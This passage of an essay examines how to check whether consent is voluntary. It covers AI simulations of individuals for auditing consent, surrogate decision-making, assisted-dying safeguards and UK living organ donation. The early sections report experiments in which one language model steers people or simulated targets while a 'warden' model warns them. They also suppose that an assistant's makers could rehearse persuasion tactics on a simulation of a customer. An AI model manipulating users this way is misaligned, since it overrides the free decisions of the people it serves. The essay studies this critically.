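Some people are harder to simulate than others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to be more accurate for people who were richer, better educated, or moderate in their politics and religious attendance. In Park and colleagues' newer simulations, the accuracy gaps by income and education were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answered themselves. But the gap by religious attendance was wider when the model had a person's full record than when it had only demographic facts. This is worrying because people with unusual convictions are already the most at risk of a false fail.

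Medical refusals show how large the errors can be. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death to prevent a flu that kills 10 per cent of those it affects. About 45 per cent of people refused, but only 4 per cent of their simulated twins did. Even if all those twins belonged to people who refused, the simulations missed about nine in ten refusals. An auditor who trusted the simulations would have suspected hundreds of people of not meaning what they said.

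Even a much better simulation could be wrong about most of the agreements it flags as dependent on persuasion. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agreements did depend on persuasion, and that the simulation correctly predicts what people would have said without persuasion 73 per cent of the time. It would flag 73 of those 100 agreements, but also 243 of the other 900, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

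### How well relatives predict patients' wishes

Medicine already relies on stand-ins when a patient cannot decide. A relative often decides for her, and in many places he is supposed to choose what she would have chosen. Researchers test how accurate relatives are by asking patients what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and asking the relatives to predict the patients' answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which compared 19,526 pairs of responses from 2,595 patients and their surrogates. Overall, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*.

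Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand made no significant difference. But results vary a lot between studies. In research that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71, and a study of 50 pairs did find that earlier discussions helped.

High agreement can also hide a failure to predict individuals, as it does with twins. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. They agreed in 96 per cent of cases, mainly because nearly every patient wanted the drug. Of the five patients who did not want it, surrogates identified only one.

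In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. One objection, set out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values instead of correlations with her age or race. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on text from or about the individual patient. The idea was then untested. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since used somewhat different methods to build a similar prototype, which was up to 70.6 per cent accurate. Relatives are typically estimated to be about as accurate, although those estimates come from other studies.

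Critics of the personalised predictor raise several problems that would also affect an audit of Maria's consent. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worry that the model could give the most common view in its training data when the patient holds the opposite one. Earp and colleagues reply that better fine-tuning could solve this. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent by fine-tuning a model on other participants' answers to the same questions, but the two fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined got worse at telling people apart.

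Other critics object to using social media as data because people post the version of their lives they want others to see. Earp and colleagues suggest interviews and questionnaires as alternatives, but note that people may also give polished answers when they plan their future care.

It is also hard to tell whether such a prediction was right. A patient who recovers can say what she wants now, but that may differ from what she would have said before her illness. Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on competent people, using hypothetical scenarios. That would be a sensible start for consent audits too, although Maria, a bit like the recovered patient, can no longer answer as she would have before the week began.

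### Would a simulation change its mind when Maria would?

A simulation may predict the answers people give and still be wrong about what would change those answers. The simulated twins in Twin-2K-500 reproduced the classic framing effect as a group. But each human participant saw only one frame, and the same one on the retest, so the data cannot show whether the twins would have changed their answers when their human counterparts would.

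They may have reproduced the effect only because published research on it was in the training data. In the Columbia studies, twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a new one, and Peng and colleagues think this is probably the reason. An auditor who tested famous wordings could therefore find a strong effect that would not carry over to the wording Maria heard.

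Language models also have their own sensitivities to wording. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, whom Earp and colleagues cite as a critic, points out that politeness and word choice regularly affect a model's output. If the simulated Maria says yes to one wording and no to another, the real Maria might still give the same answer to both. The simulations by Park and colleagues also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, by a median factor of 4.9, though they were good at predicting which effects would be larger. An audit that exaggerated the effect of wording as much would reject many stable answers.

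Researchers could check the simulations without asking anyone twice. The simulations would predict which of 1,000 people would change their answer if the question were worded differently, and each person would then see one wording at random. If the predictions were any good, the wording should affect answers much more among the people predicted to change than among the rest.

For persuasion, the closest comparison comes from Wachowiak and colleagues, who ran 16,212 simulated conversations as well as an experiment with people. In the simulations, a language model played the person another model was trying to steer. In the 9,408 conversations that measured the warden's overall effect, steering succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden and 12.3 per cent with one, compared with 65.4 and 30.4 per cent among people. The warden also reduced benign assistants' success more in the simulations,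 by 14.8 points.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The simulations covered 14 scenarios and the human experiment only four. The simulated targets also had invented personality and knowledge profiles, so they did not match individual human participants. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore ran further simulations of the four human scenarios, with the same steering model and warden. Without the warden, steering rates were close to the human ones in every scenario except the request for file access. But the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, except in the investment scenario. Any single target model also predicted people badly because its decisions were too uniform. Averaging several models helped, but the researchers still warn against using these simulations to estimate how susceptible people are.

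An auditor might notice if the simulated Maria were too hard to persuade, because she would refuse even after the full transcript. It would be harder to notice if she obeyed a warden too readily, because the real Maria never had a warden and so gave no answer to compare. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that a single warning would have changed the real Maria's mind.

### Permission, and practice for persuaders

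Even a perfect simulation could not authorise a transfer, because predicting Maria's answer does not replace asking her. If a simulation suggests that she would have refused without the week of conversations, the auditor should tell her so and ask her again.

People who have made decisions for patients seem wary of leaving those decisions to a prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of tools that predict what a patient would want. But the surrogates thought they themselves should determine how decisions are made, and feared that others might use the tools to deny patients expensive care. A company with a simulation of each customer might similarly be tempted to consult the simulations and stop asking the customers.

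A simulation that predicts Maria well could also help persuade her. The assistant's makers could try a thousand approaches on it and use the one that most often gets a yes. In the human warden experiment, giving the steering model a participant's personality scores and answers to a few knowledge questions did not significantly increase its success. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit, and a short profile is much less useful than a simulation for testing approaches.

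Simulations may also become useful to persuaders before they are reliable enough for auditors. A company that approaches a million customers can profit from a simulation only slightly better than guessing, and if one approach fails, it can try another the next evening. An auditor using the same simulation would wrongly reject many people's decisions. Earp and colleagues note that a predictor can run on a local computer without sending data to anyone, so Maria could keep her record from the company. But the assistant's makers may already have all her conversations with it, which could be enough to build their own simulation.

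## How is voluntariness checked before assisted dying?

In assisted dying, a clinician responds to a patient's request by giving her drugs that end her life or prescribing them for her to take herself. The laws that allow this require the request to be voluntary. Assessors have to judge that before she dies, while she can still withdraw the request, because they can't ask her afterwards whether she is glad she made it. Some of the legal safeguards resemble the tests proposed for authentic consent.

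### What five laws require

| | Requests | Minimum wait | Independent assessors | Witnesses | If an assessor suspects pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oregon** | Two oral, one written | 15 days between the oral requests, unless the patient is likely to die sooner | Two physicians | Two | May not prescribe unless the request is voluntary |
| **Canada** | One written, then consent immediately beforehand | None if death is reasonably foreseeable, otherwise 90 days from the first assessment | Two doctors or nurse practitioners | One | Must find the patient ineligible if the request results from external pressure |
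| **Victoria** | A first request, a written declaration and a final request | 9 days between first and final request, with an exception for imminent death | Two doctors | Two | May not approve unless the patient is acting voluntarily and without coercion |
| **New Zealand** | One spoken, one signed form, then consent immediately beforehand | None fixed | Two doctors, plus a psychiatrist if either doubts the patient's competence | None besides the doctor | Must stop the process and tell the patient |
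| **Netherlands** | One, which need not be written | None | The patient's doctor and at least one independent doctor | None | May not proceed unless convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered |

The entries for New Zealand and the Netherlands describe the Acts as passed in 2019 and 2001, respectively. Victoria's parliament amended its law in November 2025, which will shorten the minimum wait to five days (Victorian Department of Health, *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*). The change takes effect by 19 April 2027 at the latest (Parliament of Victoria, *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025).

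The laws also describe pressure differently. Canada's *Criminal Code* requires a request that "was not made as a result of external pressure". Read literally, this excludes only requests caused by pressure, so a patient whose nephew keeps hinting about his inheritance could still qualify if she had made up her mind before he started. In New Zealand, a doctor who has reasonable grounds to suspect that a patient is not expressing her wish free from pressure must stop, and need not work out whether she would have asked anyway. That rule should produce fewer false passes, but it could also fail a patient who had already wanted an assisted death for months before her nephew began to pressure her.

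In England and Wales, assisted dying is still illegal. The House of Commons passed a bill in June 2025 to allow it for adults expected to die within six months, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026. Lauren Edwards MP introduced a nearly identical bill in June, and the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026), opponents objected, among other things, that vulnerable people might be coerced. They did so even though an expert panel would also have had to approve each request after two doctors had. A commissioner who had served as a senior judge would have appointed the panels' members, according to Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Returns To Parliament* (2026). Another bill remains possible, and Mullock (2026) wrote in October, in *Assisted dying's journey through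 Parliament comes to a halt*, that the debate was far from over.

### One assessment, step by step

Ruth is an invented 78-year-old Canadian patient who will soon die of lung cancer. She lives with her son Daniel, who has cut his working hours to look after her. She signs a request for an assisted death in front of an independent witness, as Canadian law requires. The witness can confirm that Ruth signed and that he saw nobody pressuring her, but he has no duty to find out why she wants to die.

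A careful assessor would ask Daniel to leave the room before talking to Ruth, as a simple test of what she says when he isn't listening. The assessor learns a great deal if her answer changes, but less if it stays the same, because Daniel could still be influencing her. Ruth knows that she is going home with him, and she may have spent months hearing about his overdraft.

The assessor might then ask who first mentioned assisted dying, because the history of her wish matters on accounts of autonomy like Christman's. If Daniel had raised the subject and kept returning to it, that would be worrying, though a son can also mention an option that his mother turns out to want. New Zealand's Act forbids health practitioners to raise assisted dying with a patient. That rules out one source of pressure but leaves some patients unaware that they have the option.

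The assessor next asks about family and money, for example who pays for Ruth's care, who will inherit the house, and whether she would still want to die if a nurse came every day. The last question is another counterfactual test, but it relies on Ruth to predict her own reaction. If a nurse were available, offering her one would be a better test.

The assessor must also make sure that Ruth knows what else could relieve her suffering, including palliative care, which treats pain and other symptoms without trying to cure the disease. This is the closest the process comes to a reflection test. It also slightly resembles hearing a rival adviser, but someone who explains palliative care doesn't have to argue against Ruth's reasons for turning it down.

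A second practitioner then assesses the patient independently. He may notice something the first one missed, but he seldom argues against the request, with good reason, since a forceful opponent could also talk patients out of authentic requests. But this means two assessors can approve a request without anyone having put the best case against it to the patient.

Finally, immediately before giving Ruth the drugs, the practitioner must offer her the chance to withdraw and must get her express consent. Repeating the question tests whether her answer is stable, so it can catch a request made on a bad day. It is much less likely to catch sustained pressure, because if Daniel is still complaining about money two weeks later, Ruth will probably give the same answer. A longer wait might even give him more time to pressure her.

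### How much time patients have to reconsider

Many patients have little time in which a change of mind could show. According to Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025), the median time between request and death in 2024 was 15 days for patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable and 118 days for the others. The first group made up 95.6 per cent of those who had an assisted death. The Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026) reports that 193 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, or 30 per cent, were exempt from the waiting periods because they had little time left.

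These exemptions are hard to object to. A fortnight's delay is a reasonable precaution for someone with five months to live, but it amounts to a refusal for someone with ten days. However, the exemptions make the check on stability weakest for the patients closest to death, who are often also the most ill and the most dependent on others.

Some Canadian patients lose the capacity to decide before they can give final confirmation of their request for an assisted death. Since 2021, patients whose death is foreseeable have been able to prepare for this by consenting in advance to an assisted death on a chosen date. In 2024, 785 people died under such an arrangement. The advance consent becomes invalid if the patient shows refusal or resistance after losing capacity.

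In Oregon, the final check is different because patients take the drugs themselves and can choose not to. Of the 458 people who received prescriptions in 2025 and whose decision is known, 100 never took the drugs and died of other causes. A patient who keeps the drugs for two months before taking them has had many chances to do nothing. But often no clinician is there to see whether anyone is hurrying her. Among the 2025 cases in which the Oregon Health Authority knows who was present when the patient took the drugs, 57 per cent had no doctor or other health care provider there, and 21 per cent had no volunteer either.

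### What assessors find

Canada publishes unusually detailed figures on requests that do not end in an assisted death. As of June 2026, the latest available figures were for 2024, according to Global News' *10 years of legal medical assistance in dying in Canada*.

| Outcome of requests in Canada, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 16,499 | 73.2% |
| Death from another cause first | 4,017 | 17.8% |
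| Found ineligible | 1,327 | 5.9% |
| Withdrawn | 692 | 3.1% |

Assessors found that 45 of the ineligible requests were not voluntary, about one in 500 of all requests. They rejected many more people for lacking the capacity to decide (425 cases) or for not suffering in the way the law requires (402).

Oregon has no comparable figure. Jeanne (2023) explained to Irish legislators in *Opening statement* that the two physicians report that a patient meets the requirements when one of them writes the prescription. The annual summaries draw on those reports and on death certificates, so they omit patients whose doctors suspected pressure and declined to prescribe. They do show that doctors referred only two of the patients who died in 2025 for a psychiatric or psychological evaluation, but such a referral is meant to establish whether a disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, and it may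 not reveal pressure from a relative.

Withdrawn requests are the closest thing in the Canadian data to failed reflection tests. Practitioners could give more than one reason for each withdrawal. In 315 cases the person accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and in 196 they decided against an assisted death after learning more about it. Sixty-eight people withdrew when the practitioner was about to proceed. That is about four for every thousand who went ahead, so asking for consent one last time rarely changes the outcome.

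A withdrawal doesn't show that the original request was inauthentic. A patient who asks to die because of pain may withdraw her request once a new drug controls it, even though her values may not have changed. The 196 who learned more about assisted dying are more likely to have made an inauthentic request, since they may not have fully understood what they were asking for.

In 55 cases, people who mattered to the patient, such as relatives or religious leaders, did not support her choice. Some of these patients were presumably persuaded, while others may have given in to pressure. Assessors have to establish that a request to die is free from external pressure, but nobody has to check this for a withdrawal. The asymmetry is defensible because a patient who wrongly withdraws can usually ask again if she lives long enough. Still, practitioners recorded slightly more withdrawals involving this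 kind of opposition than requests that failed because of pressure to die.

### Is pressure rare, or do assessors miss it?

The 45 cases could reflect very different amounts of coercion. Canada had about 50 pressured requests in 2024 if assessors detect 90 per cent of them, but about 450 if they detect 10 per cent. The count also includes any false alarms, which would make up about 22 of the 45 if assessors wrongly suspected pressure in one of every thousand voluntary requests.

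Someone who thinks coercion is rare can point out that most of these patients are already dying, so a relative who hopes to inherit has little to gain from hastening their deaths. Practitioners also spoke directly to the patient in virtually all cases where an assisted death went ahead, and most used other sources as well, such as medical records, relatives or colleagues involved in the patient's care. People under pressure might also decide not to ask for an assisted death if they know that assessors will look for signs of pressure.

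The official figure may also be too low. An assessor who finds that a patient lacks capacity can stop without considering whether somebody pressured the patient into asking. Health Canada warns that many practitioners may not report requests they turn down before starting a formal assessment. And in 21.2 per cent of assisted deaths where natural death was foreseeable, the practitioner listed only one source of information about voluntariness. If that source was the patient, the check would have missed any pressure she was too frightened or loyal to report.

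There is a hint that closer scrutiny finds more pressure, which would make the figure easier to interpret. Assessors took much longer and used more sources when the patient's natural death was not reasonably foreseeable. They rejected 9 of these 1,233 requests as involuntary (0.73 per cent), compared with 21 of 20,399 (0.10 per cent) when death was foreseeable. Although nine cases is a small number, chance is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. But the two groups differ in other ways. People who have been ill for decades may depend on others for longer and so face more pressure, and a relative has more to gain when the patient might otherwise live for years. I don't think we can tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from better detection.

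Pressure on patients may be getting harder to detect in Oregon. In 2025, the prescribing doctor had known the patient for a median of four weeks, compared with nine weeks between 1998 and 2023. A doctor who met Ruth last month cannot compare how she is now with how she was before. But a family doctor of thirty years may also know Daniel well and find it hard to suspect him.

### How anyone could measure detection

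Official counts of coercion include only the cases that assessors noticed, so researchers would have to create test cases to measure how often assessors miss it. They could train actors to play patients, give half of them a history of pressure from a relative, and see how often clinicians detect it. Clinicians who know they are in a study would probably be more suspicious than usual, so the result might be an upper limit on the detection rate in ordinary practice.

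Checking whether two assessors agree is easier, but their overall rate of agreement is misleading. Suppose two assessors see the same 1,000 patients and each suspects pressure in 10. Even if they never suspect the same patient, they agree about the other 980, or 98 per cent. A better measure is how much the two groups of suspected cases overlap.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both assessors missed. Suppose that, in a much larger group, the first assessor identifies 30 pressured patients, the second identifies 20, and 10 patients are on both lists. The second assessor has found a third of the patients on the first one's list. If she finds a third of all pressured patients, there must be about 60:

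30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60.

Together the assessors have identified 40 cases, so both have missed about 20. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some, then catch more and see how many are marked. The method assumes that neither assessor raises false alarms and that their chances of noticing a case are independent. The second assumption is doubtful here because crude threats are easier than subtle ones for both assessors to spot, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The assessors would also have to write down their suspicions before talking to each other.

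### Feeling like a burden

Ruth might tell the assessor, truthfully, that nobody has pressed her to do anything. She just doesn't want Daniel to lose his job and spend his savings on her. This concern is common. Among Canadians who had an assisted death in 2024, 48.4 per cent of those whose natural death was foreseeable, and 50.3 per cent of the others, felt that they were a burden on family, friends or caregivers. In Oregon, the proportion was 39.8 per cent in 2025 and 45.7 per cent over the whole period since the law took effect.

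That comes to roughly 8,000 Canadians in one year, compared with 45 whose requests assessors rejected as involuntary. So whether such a feeling counts as pressure could matter far more than how well assessors spot threats.

Critics who think that feeling like a burden can count as pressure say an interview is the wrong tool for finding it. Canadian law refers to external pressure and New Zealand's to pressure from another person, so an assessor naturally looks for someone applying it. But a patient can come to see herself as a burden without anyone suggesting that she should die. Daniel may only have sighed over the bills for two years, or Ruth may have absorbed the idea from how people talk about the cost of looking after the old. By the time the assessor meets her, she sincerely believes it, and a private conversation won't change that. Health Canada acknowledges that some researchers have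 questioned the role this feeling plays in motivating requests, and whether it reflects a lack of home care and support for caregivers.

The opposing view is that concern for one's family is an ordinary and often admirable reason for acting. Parents consider their children's interests when they choose a job, buy a house or write a will, and nobody thinks those decisions are less their own. Rejecting Ruth's request because she was thinking of Daniel would in effect require dying people to be selfish. On Frankfurt's view, what matters is whether she wants to be moved by this concern, and she may well say it is the part of herself she is proudest of.

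I find this a convincing argument against disqualifying such requests altogether, but a weaker one against looking further, because Ruth's concern depends on a belief about Daniel that may be false. He may be glad to look after her and dread her death. Assessors could ask him, and they often do talk to relatives. But the relative best able to correct a patient's belief may also be the one who gave it to her, and would then have good reason to tell the assessor that she has never been any trouble.

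Health Canada offers some reassurance about the role of feeling like a burden, which was the only recorded source of suffering in fewer than five cases in 2024 and one of only two sources in 18 cases. When death was foreseeable, patients who felt like a burden also had more sources of suffering on average, 6.8 compared with 5.1. But the 6.8 includes the feeling itself, and without it the difference shrinks to 5.8 compared with 5.1. A long list of sources also doesn't show which one was decisive. A patient might have put up with pain, tiredness and lost independence for another year if she had not felt like a burden on her son.

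Offering practical help is probably more informative than another interview. If Ruth gets a daily nurse and Daniel goes back to full-time work, she may withdraw her request. That would show that her request depended on her circumstances, but not that it was inauthentic, since she may have judged those circumstances correctly. If she still wants to die with that help in place, her concern for Daniel was probably not the deciding factor. If there is no nurse to offer, her request may still express her values, but in a situation she should never have been in. Her consent can still be valid, but she may have a complaint against whoever left her with so few options.

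## How is voluntariness checked before living organ donation?

Wanting to help a relative is an ordinary reason for donating a kidney, whereas a dying patient's wish to spare her family can make people doubt her request. In living organ donation, surgeons remove an organ, or part of one, from a living person and transplant it into someone else. Most British donors give a kidney. The Human Tissue Authority's *HTA approves 77 living organ donations in January 2026* reports that 74 of that month's cases involved kidneys and three involved parts of livers.

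In a hypothetical case, Grace is considering giving a kidney to her brother Peter, who is on dialysis because his kidneys have failed. Donating would not benefit her physical health, and it carries a risk of death of about 1 in 3,000, according to a model report in the Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015, last updated in 2024). Grace says she couldn't live with herself if she refused. She might say this because she loves Peter, or because her mother has told her for months that she is his only chance.

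Counterfactual tests are hard to apply here. An assessor has to imagine a family in which Peter is just as ill but nobody presses Grace to donate. Asking whether she would donate if he were well would be useless, because his illness is her reason for donating. Even if nobody pressed her, she would find it hard to refuse, because she would have to watch him stay on dialysis.

### The British procedure, step by step

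The Human Tissue Authority, a public regulator, assesses every living organ donation in the United Kingdom. Its *Code F* (2023) explains that it is a crime to remove an organ from a living person for transplantation without the authority's approval, so Grace's valid consent is not enough by itself.

Doctors on the transplant team first explain to her the operation, its risks and the chance that the kidney will fail in Peter's body, and tell her that she can withdraw at any time before the kidney is removed. She also has to sign a form saying that she is receiving no payment or other benefit, according to the Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance for living organ donors* (2023). Her doctor then refers the case to the authority through an independent assessor.

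The assessor does not need medical training, but cannot belong to the clinical team, be connected to the family, or be the person who explained the risks to Grace. The authority trains and accredits assessors, but most are based in hospitals that perform transplants or refer patients for transplant. The hospital provides their resources and sometimes pays them, so although they are independent of the transplant team, they are not always independent of the hospital.

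The assessor must talk to Grace and Peter separately. Grace has to describe the operation and its risks herself. The assessor may prompt her but should not supply the answers. If she doesn't understand the risks, the interview stops until a doctor has explained them again. She must also spend some time alone with the assessor. If they talk by video, the assessor asks her to turn the camera around the room to show that she is alone. Relatives may not interpret for her.

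After interviewing the donor and recipient separately, the assessor sees them together and watches how they behave. The law does not require this joint interview, but the Human Tissue Authority does unless it grants an exemption, for example to a donor who wants to stay anonymous. The authority lists warning signs, such as a donor who seems coached, lets others answer for her or does not hold her own passport. A large difference in wealth, education or age between donor and recipient is another reason to ask more questions.

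Rewards are somewhat easier to define than pressure. Any financial or material advantage counts, even a trivial sum, although donors may recover their travel costs and lost earnings. But the guidance gives the example of a recipient who pays for a family holiday after the transplant and invites the donor. The holiday might have no effect on the donor's decision, or it might be her only reason for going ahead. The assessor has to ask both the donor and the recipient what the holiday means to them.

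The assessor then sends the authority a confidential report, which the clinical team does not see and which must give evidence and reasons. The guidance rejects a sample report that says only that there was no duress and that the donor seemed to be acting voluntarily. The sample it accepts records that the donor contacted the hospital herself, that she finds her sister's suffering upsetting, and that both sisters denied any pressure. Her contacting the hospital first is useful evidence about how her decision arose. The denials are weaker evidence, because a family that had successfully pressured her would probably say the same.

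Assessors have no set form for evaluating donors during the interview, according to a freedom of information reply from the Human Tissue Authority (2025). The authority also declined to release its training materials because criminals might use them. Withholding them makes it harder to coach a donor, but also harder for outsiders to judge whether two assessors would treat the same donor alike.

### Who decides, and by what standard

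The assessor reports to the authority, which makes the decision. A member of its staff would normally decide Grace's case. A panel of three board members decides when the donor is a child or lacks capacity, when she gives a kidney to a stranger through the national scheme, or when donors who do not match their own relatives give to each other's relatives instead. A less senior person therefore decides on an ordinary gift from sister to brother than on a gift to a stranger, although family pressure seems more likely between siblings.

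The authority must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the donor has validly consented and that nobody has given or will give a reward. It interprets duress and coercion, which the law does not distinguish, as pressure that has "overborne" a person's will so that she can no longer make an independent decision. Under the guidance, a donor's consent may be invalid if someone else is pressuring her, and it is invalid if she is donating only because of that pressure.

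This resembles Canada's rule for assisted dying more than New Zealand's. If Grace's mother keeps pressing her to donate but Grace would donate without the pressure, the authority can approve the donation. Under a stricter rule, the mother's tactlessness could stop Grace from giving Peter a kidney she wants to give him.

The guidance treats pressure that donors put on themselves differently. Assessors should ask about this pressure and report it, because the conversation may reveal other people's influence, but self-imposed pressure is unlikely to lead to a refusal. That seems right for a sister who feels a duty to help. It is less reassuring if Grace's mother largely instilled her sense of duty, because Grace may then sincerely describe the pressure as her own.

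### Five years without a refusal

The Human Tissue Authority's *2024/25 review* (2025) reports that it approved 1,115 living donations in the year to March 2025 and 1,119 the year before. Fewer people donate than are approved. NHSBT, the public body that allocates organs, recorded 994 living donors in 2024/25 and 953 in 2025/26 (*Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data*, 2026). The gap does not measure how many donors changed their minds, because surgery can take place months after approval and the authority approves some pairs before they have a match.

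The authority refused no applications between January 2017 and December 2021, according to another freedom of information reply (Human Tissue Authority, 2022). It approves about 1,100 applications in a normal year and approved 561 in the first year of the pandemic, so it probably received more than 4,000 over those five years. Canadian assessors reject about one in 500 requests for assisted dying as involuntary. At that rate, the authority would have refused about eight of 4,000 applications.

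Some donors may have been under pressure despite the zero. Transplant teams probably turn away many doubtful donors before referring them. A donor can also tell the assessor that she wants to stop, and her doctor then withdraws the referral, so the authority does not have to decide. The interview may therefore have protected some donors without leading to a refusal. But the figure would also be zero if assessors missed every pressured donor, or if the authority's definition of duress excluded most family pressure.

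The authority could help distinguish between these explanations by publishing how many referrals doctors withdraw after the interview, and why. A large number would suggest that the private conversation matters more than the formal decision. Researchers still wouldn't know how many pressured donors say nothing, and could estimate that only with something like the trained actors proposed for assisted dying.

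### An advocate instead of an assessor

Since 2007, US federal rules have required hospitals that transplant organs from living donors to provide an independent living donor advocate or a team of them. The advocate must not be routinely involved in transplants. The advocate's job is to advise donors, protect their interests, respect their decisions, and make sure those decisions are informed and free from coercion.

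| | British independent assessor | American donor advocate |
|---|---|---|
| **How appointed** | Hospitals nominate candidates, and the regulator trains and accredits them | The transplant hospital appoints them |
| **Main task** | To report evidence to the regulator | To advise and protect the donor |
| **Who approves the donation** | The regulator | The transplant hospital |

Unlike an assessor, an advocate can explain to Grace what recovery involves, suggest questions for the surgeon, or help her work out how to tell her mother that she needs more time. But if Grace insists on donating and the advocate suspects pressure, the advocate's duty to respect Grace's decision may conflict with the duty to protect her. The British system avoids this conflict by giving assessors a narrower job.

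The federal rules leave much of the advocate's role undefined. In a national survey of American advocates published in 2012, Jennifer Steel and colleagues found considerable variation in how hospitals selected and trained advocates, what the advocates did, and how they handled ethical problems. An advocate at one hospital might therefore question Grace closely about her family, while an advocate at another might mostly check her medical knowledge. This variation alone does not show which approach detects more pressure.

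### Letting a donor withdraw without blame

Suppose Grace privately tells the team that she doesn't want to donate but is afraid of what her family will say. Following a familiar practice in American transplant medicine, the hospital tells Peter only that she is not a suitable donor, without giving medical details or mentioning her reluctance. American transplant policy requires hospitals to let potential donors withdraw in a protected and confidential way, but that requirement alone doesn't oblige them to use this wording.

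Defenders can say that the statement is true, because a person who does not freely consent is unsuitable however healthy her kidneys are. They can add that Grace is a patient with a right to confidentiality, so Peter has no claim to know why she dropped out. Critics reply that a true statement can still mislead. Peter will probably conclude that the doctors found something wrong with her, and the doctors know this. He may worry about an inherited disease or urge her to get a second opinion.

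An invented diagnosis would be much worse than a general statement because it would be a plain lie and could affect her relatives' own medical decisions.

The statement is easier to defend if the hospital uses it for everyone. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who drop out, 80 have a medical reason and 20 do not want to donate. If all 100 families hear the same statement, the chance that a particular person was unwilling stays at 20 per cent. But if doctors explain the medical reason in 60 cases and use the general statement in the other 40, half the people it covers are unwilling, so a suspicious family can learn a lot from it. Announcing the uniform policy in advance misleads people less and protects unwilling donors better, although families may still compare what they were told if medically unsuitable donors usually share their results.

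Making it easier to refuse has a major advantage over trying to detect pressure, because nobody has to decide whether Grace's consent is authentic. She can act on what she knows about her family, even if no assessor would have noticed it. Her mother has less reason to punish her, since she cannot tell whether Grace withdrew or failed a blood test. If Grace knows she can withdraw this way and still wants to donate, her consent is better evidence of what she wants than if refusing would have caused a family row.

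Withdrawing is easiest before the family knows that Grace is a match, but by the time she meets a British assessor, she has been through the medical tests and may have a provisional date for surgery. The authority's rules do help with confidentiality at that stage, since it can withhold its full reasons for refusing a case if disclosing them would breach a duty of confidence.

A private way out doesn't help someone who has come to believe that only a selfish person would use it. It can also move the pressure to the next relative, perhaps a younger brother. The statement makes it easier for Grace to refuse, but if she withdraws in a panic and changes her mind a month later, she may have to explain why she is suddenly suitable.

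### Can a questionnaire measure voluntariness?

Researchers have also tried to measure how free people feel when they make medical decisions. William Gardner and colleagues published the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale in 1993. Psychiatric patients answer true or false to five statements about their admission, such as "I chose to come into the hospital." Scores run from 0 to 5, and a higher score means the patient felt more coerced.

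Replacing "admission" with "donation" would not always work. Grace might have decided freely to donate and still truthfully say that it was not her idea, because Peter asked her.

The Decision Making Control Instrument, which Victoria Miller and colleagues published in 2011, has nine statements and covers decisions about treatment and research. They tested it on parents who had recently made decisions for seriously ill children. The parents rated how much they agreed with statements such as that the decision was up to them or that they had felt powerless. The statements fall into three groups, covering the person's own control, the absence of control, and control by others.

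Both scales have shown good internal consistency, a kind of reliability that means people tend to answer related items in similar ways. This doesn't show that the answers are true. A donor who hides that her mother pressured her will probably hide it on every item, so her answers will still be consistent.

Miller and colleagues compared their instrument with measures of trust and confidence in making decisions, among others, but those measures also relied on the parents' own answers. In related work, the MacArthur researchers compared patients' accounts of what others had done to them with hospital records and with accounts from clinicians and relatives. Such comparisons can help establish whether somebody made a threat, but they cannot show whether the patient would have decided differently without it.

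Neither scale was designed for organ donors, and a donor who wants approval can easily guess which answers will help. The scales may be more useful for comparing hospitals than for judging Grace. If donors answered anonymously after surgery, and those at one hospital reported much less control than similar donors elsewhere, that would be a good reason to examine how that hospital treats its donors.

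### What remains uncertain about one donor

By the end of the British procedure, the authority can be fairly sure that Grace is Peter's sister, that she can describe the operation and its risks, and that she said in private she wants to go ahead. It can also be sure she had a chance to stop. It knows much less about what she would have done if her mother had kept quiet, even though the guidance makes her consent invalid if pressure is her only reason for donating.

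Suppose Grace tells the assessor that her mother raises the subject every day, but that she would donate anyway. The assessor could ask when she first thought of donating, and whether she had decided before her mother got involved. He could also ask what usually happens when she says no to her family. If her mother has always responded with months of silence, Grace's assurance deserves less weight than the same words from a woman whose family accepts a refusal.

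## Can agreement be manufactured and still pass every test?

An assessor can usefully ask Grace whether she would donate without her mother's pressure, because Grace may still be able to tell her own wishes from her mother's. But if the pressure had changed what she wanted, she could answer every question honestly without revealing its influence.

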